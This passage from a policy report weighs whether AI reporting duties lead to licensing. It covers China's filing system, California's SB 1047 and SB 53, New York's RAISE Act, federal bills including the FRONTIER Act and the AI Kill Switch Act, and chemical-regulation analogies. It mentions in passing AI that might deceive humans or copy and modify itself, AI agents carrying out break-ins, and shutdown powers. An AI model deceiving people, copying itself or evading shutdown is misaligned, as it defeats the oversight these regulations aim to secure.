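The filing system addresses catastrophic risk only briefly, and less than it used to. In its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass rate for these risks. The national standard omits the chapter containing this passage, and its list of 31 risks does not name these dangers. A separate framework that TC260 published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is guidance and creates no filing duty.

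Under new rules on research ethics, officials could learn about a project from an application for expert review before training begins, when there is not yet any service. An August 2025 draft required this review, after an institution's own ethics check, for research on systems that merge humans with machines, systems that guide public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making, according to Mondaq. The draft selected projects by purpose, so a developer could argue that a general-purpose language model was not covered, however much compute the developer planned to use. The government has since issued the measures on a trial basis, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

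In July 2026, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up work on a national AI law. Such a law could turn the generative AI filing into a formal licence, which the CAC cannot do through its own rules.

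## Whether information duties lead to licensing or replace it

China's generative AI filing requirement already works as a licence, although the government does not call it one in its rules. Some people expect American and European reporting duties to end up working as licences too. Others expect governments that collect reports to consider that enough and never introduce licensing.

### What each claim assumes

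An agency that licenses AI models needs to know which models the law covers, who develops them and what makes one too risky, and it needs staff who can judge an application. A reporting duty can supply all of this, because legislators have to write the definitions, companies identify themselves, and the agency hires people to read the reports. But the weakest part of the claim that reporting leads to licensing is its assumption that somebody will want to introduce licensing once reporting has made it easier.

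*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) recommends registration and reporting so that regulators can follow frontier development, and considers requiring a licence for wide deployment and possibly for development too. It argues that licensing could burden 2023 developers out of proportion to the risks, but might become warranted if models posed a severe enough threat to public safety. A government would need information from developers to recognise when models had become that dangerous.

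Licensing had prominent supporters in those years. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Senate testimony in its favour from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Opponents of regulation also expect information duties to lead to licensing, and they fear it. The White House gave this fear as one of its reasons for revoking Executive Order 14110.

The opposing claim, that reporting displaces stronger rules, assumes that public demand for action is limited and that any visible law uses up much of it. It also assumes that companies accept reporting to avoid stricter rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) made a related argument in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, that lawmakers like consumer disclosure duties, such as the small print on loans, because they seem cheap and meet little opposition, and that these duties can crowd out better regulation.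 The comparison with AI is imperfect, since many AI filings go to officials whose job is to read them.

### California's veto and the law that followed

California considered a stronger bill before it passed SB 53. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they started training it. An early version would also have set up a state body to oversee the development of such models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

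California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also warned that the bill could create a false sense of security because it ignored smaller, specialised models. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and asked experts including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to help find an evidence-based approach. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to provide information but has no shutdown requirement.

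SB 53 could not have displaced SB 1047, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year before SB 53 became law. Without SB 53, California might have had neither law. SB 53 could only have displaced a later attempt to impose a shutdown requirement like the one Newsom vetoed in 2024, but Newsom himself proposed one within nine months of SB 53 taking effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions that his recent proposals include a "kill switch" for AI.

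The summer's break-ins by AI agents, which the companies and their victims had made public themselves, are a more likely reason he changed his mind than SB 53's confidential filings. There is no sign that the filings influenced him.

The industry's position has also depended on the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed licensing in Senate testimony a year earlier. A company can consistently support federal licensing and oppose a state safety law, but a general endorsement of licensing is weak evidence that it will support any particular bill.

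### What New York removed and what it added

The RAISE Act lost most of its strongest provisions before it became law, but it also gained much of the administrative machinery that a licensing agency would need.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
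| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Safety protocol sent to the state before a company's first qualifying training run | Yes | No | No |
| Court orders against violations | Yes | Yes | Not in the act |
| Registration as a condition of operating | No | No | Yes |
| Charge for the office's costs | No | No | Yes |
| Power for an office to add reporting duties | No | No | Yes |

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain conduct by an AI model.

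New York came closest to requiring notice of a training run in the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). A company whose planned run would make it a large developer would have had to send the attorney general its safety protocol, with redactions, before the run began. A company that was already a large developer would not have had to file again before its next run, and the protocol did not have to give the run's size or dates.

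Registration did not displace this duty or the audit, because the legislature dropped both before it passed the bill in June, and registration was added only after that. The release ban was removed after passage, in Governor Hochul's negotiations with lawmakers. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of the ban, since the bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk, but lawmakers could also have addressed it with a clearer test.

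The same memorandum announced a new office to receive the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the charge for the office's costs appeared in no earlier version and has no counterpart in California. The same bargain removed the ban on dangerous releases, which fits the claim that information duties replace licensing, and created an agency that could later administer a stronger ban, which fits the claim that they lead to it.

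Hochul has since moved back towards stronger rules. In September 2026 she said the state would explore kill switches, which would let companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, calls this an about-face. Under a shutdown power, unlike a licence, a developer could start training without permission, and officials would need a reason to intervene.

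DIGIT could, on its own, make New York's registration more like a licence by demanding more information in the disclosure statement and treating an incomplete one as not filed. But under the New York State Senate (2026) text, it would almost certainly need a new law to refuse a complete statement because the company's next model seemed too dangerous.

### Federal reporting, promises and bills

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months and left no public register or permanent reporting system for a licensing agency to take over. Reporting can provide a basis for licensing only if it lasts long enough, and fear of licensing helped to end the order's reporting duty early.

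Congress has passed no binding safety law for frontier models since the executive order that required reporting was revoked. If reporting had been reducing demand for a federal licence, ending it should have increased that demand. The lack of a law is only weak evidence that reporting does not replace licensing, because the administration that revoked the order also opposed new rules.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It is more likely than any of the reporting laws to displace licensing, since opponents of regulation can cite it as proof that companies are already acting. So far it has not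 ended efforts in Congress to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues describe a plan by Representative Lori Trahan to expand her bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A business leaders' group has also called for the government to have the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules three weeks before the accord, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The call can support either claim, because a national law might add federal powers to the reports that states require, or it might replace stricter state laws with a weaker standard.

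The main bills differ in what the government could do before a model exists and after it proves dangerous.

| Bill | Before training or release | Once there is a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No release until the developer complies with a federal testing programme | Daily fines for breaking the rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, disclosures and outside audits | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend development, release or internal use |
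| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on releasing superintelligence; pause in advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | The ban and pause continue to apply |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first of these bills in 2025. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, the Department of Energy would use the test results to draw up plans for permanent federal oversight and report on them to Congress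 every year. The bill therefore provides for the information to be used in planning regulation. Developers would have to comply with the programme, but they would not need an official's finding that their models are safe.

The FRONTIER Act is the best evidence from AI law that reporting duties prepare the way for stronger powers. Broadband Breakfast described a June 2026 draft of the act with the same revenue threshold and catastrophic-risk figures as SB 53. The bill that followed in July would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Definitions written for a disclosure law were therefore used in a draft that led to a bill with a power to stop training.

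The same bill also shows the limits of that evidence. It would license the organisations that audit developers, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains, but not the models. It would override many of the state reporting rules it borrowed from. In the June draft, the transparency and audit duties expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Expiry would interrupt the gradual build-up of staff and records that a move to licensing depends on.

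None of the bills in Crowell & Moring's survey clearly requires an agency to approve each training run. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing.

### A chemicals law in which notice became approval

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is an American example of a notice requirement turning into an approval requirement. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance. The agency could extend the review, restrict the chemical or prohibit it. If it did nothing, the company could start production when the period ended.

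The company did not have to test the chemical before giving notice. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. When data were missing, the EPA compared new chemicals with similar ones that scientists had already studied. It had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals since 1979 and acted to reduce the risks of roughly 3,500, or 11 per cent.

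Since Congress amended the law in 2016, a company can no longer start manufacturing a new chemical just because the EPA has not responded. The EPA must first make a finding on every new chemical. If the agency misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company must still wait. The House passed the amendment by 403 votes to 12. Chemical companies supported reform partly because states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves and customers had lost confidence in the federal review. AI developers who ask for one national standard today have a similar reason.

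This history supports both claims. For 40 years, Congress left a weak notice system in place. When it decided to require approval, the agency already had a review period, specialist staff, legal powers and an inventory of chemicals, so Congress could make the change without building a system from scratch.

Requiring approval also made the process much slower. The Government Accountability Office reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of these reviews within 90 days. The company in the earlier example fixes its plan on 1 February and wants to start training on 1 May. If it sent its notice on 1 February, the 1976 rule would delay the run by one day. The 2016 rule, with reviews as slow as the EPA's, would probably leave the chips idle for longer, at a cost of $72 million a month.

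### A disclosure law that stayed one

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. After 40 years, the program still only requires disclosure, and officials cannot use it to forbid a release.

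Companies responded to the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that when the EPA first published the figures, in June 1989, the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose stock fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

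The true reduction was probably smaller than reported. A plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can drop below the reporting threshold, and its remaining emissions then go unreported. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with the EPA's air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*. The monitors did not always show the large falls that companies reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful. Other environmental laws also became stricter in the same years, so not all of the real decline can be attributed to the inventory.

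Disclosure did not prevent those stricter laws. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require emission limits and operating permits for major sources of 189 toxic air pollutants. Supporters had used the inventory's first figures to argue for the amendment. The permits were created under a different law from the inventory and operated alongside it.

The studies of the inventory have little bearing on confidential AI filings. Investors and neighbours could put pressure on a polluter because they could see its figures. They can likewise use an AI developer's published framework or transparency report to put pressure on it, but they cannot see an EU notice or a summary of internal-use risk.

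### What makes drift likely

| Regime | Waiting period | Power to object | Fees | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | 90 days | Yes | Small | Yes |
| Toxics Release Inventory | No | No | No | Public database of releases |
| Executive Order 14110 | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | To a release; doubtful for training | No | Required but not yet published |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
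| RAISE Act | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Whether a notification duty leads to licensing depends most on whether it combines a waiting period with a power to object. Officials then have to look at each case before the activity starts, and it can go ahead if they don't object in time. Legislators can turn such a system into licensing by requiring officials to approve the activity before it starts, as Congress did with chemicals.

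Fees and registers do less to move a notification rule toward licensing. A fee protects the agency's staff from budget cuts, and a register shows which developers have failed to register, but neither requires officials to decide anything about a particular model. New York has both, and a law letting the state order a shutdown would add a power to object. New York would still need a waiting period to resemble the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The EU can already object to a release, so a fixed waiting period after the Article 52 notice would bring it closer to licensing than New York is.

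These comparisons rest on very few cases. Even the chemicals law, which had all four features, took 40 years to change. Accidents and attacks can lead to change much faster. US select agent rules mainly covered transfers between laboratories until the 2001 anthrax letters, after which Congress also required registration for possession.

### Whether reports are worth having anyway

A government can want reports without wanting licences. Officials could use the reports to warn other developers about a weakness, prepare defences against a new kind of cyberattack, or check what a company says after an accident. The reports could also show that licensing is unnecessary. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether reporting leads to licensing or replaces it, as long as the information is useful now.

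Information duties cost the largest developers little, although the usual objection is that companies pay for files that nobody reads. Even if overlapping duties in several states and the EU cost a hundred times the roughly $50,000 a year calculated earlier for the BIS reports, the total would be under 2 per cent of the cost of a $300 million training run. The burden would be greater for a smaller company relative to its size, which is a good reason to keep the revenue thresholds.

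The risk that agencies won't read what they collect is harder to dismiss. Nobody outside the government knows whether BIS used the answers to its survey, and New York's act does not expressly require DIGIT to review summaries of internal-use risk. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies here at least as well as it did to SB 1047, because the public may assume that somebody is checking. An agency should request an item only if it can name the decision the item would inform and the person who will read it.
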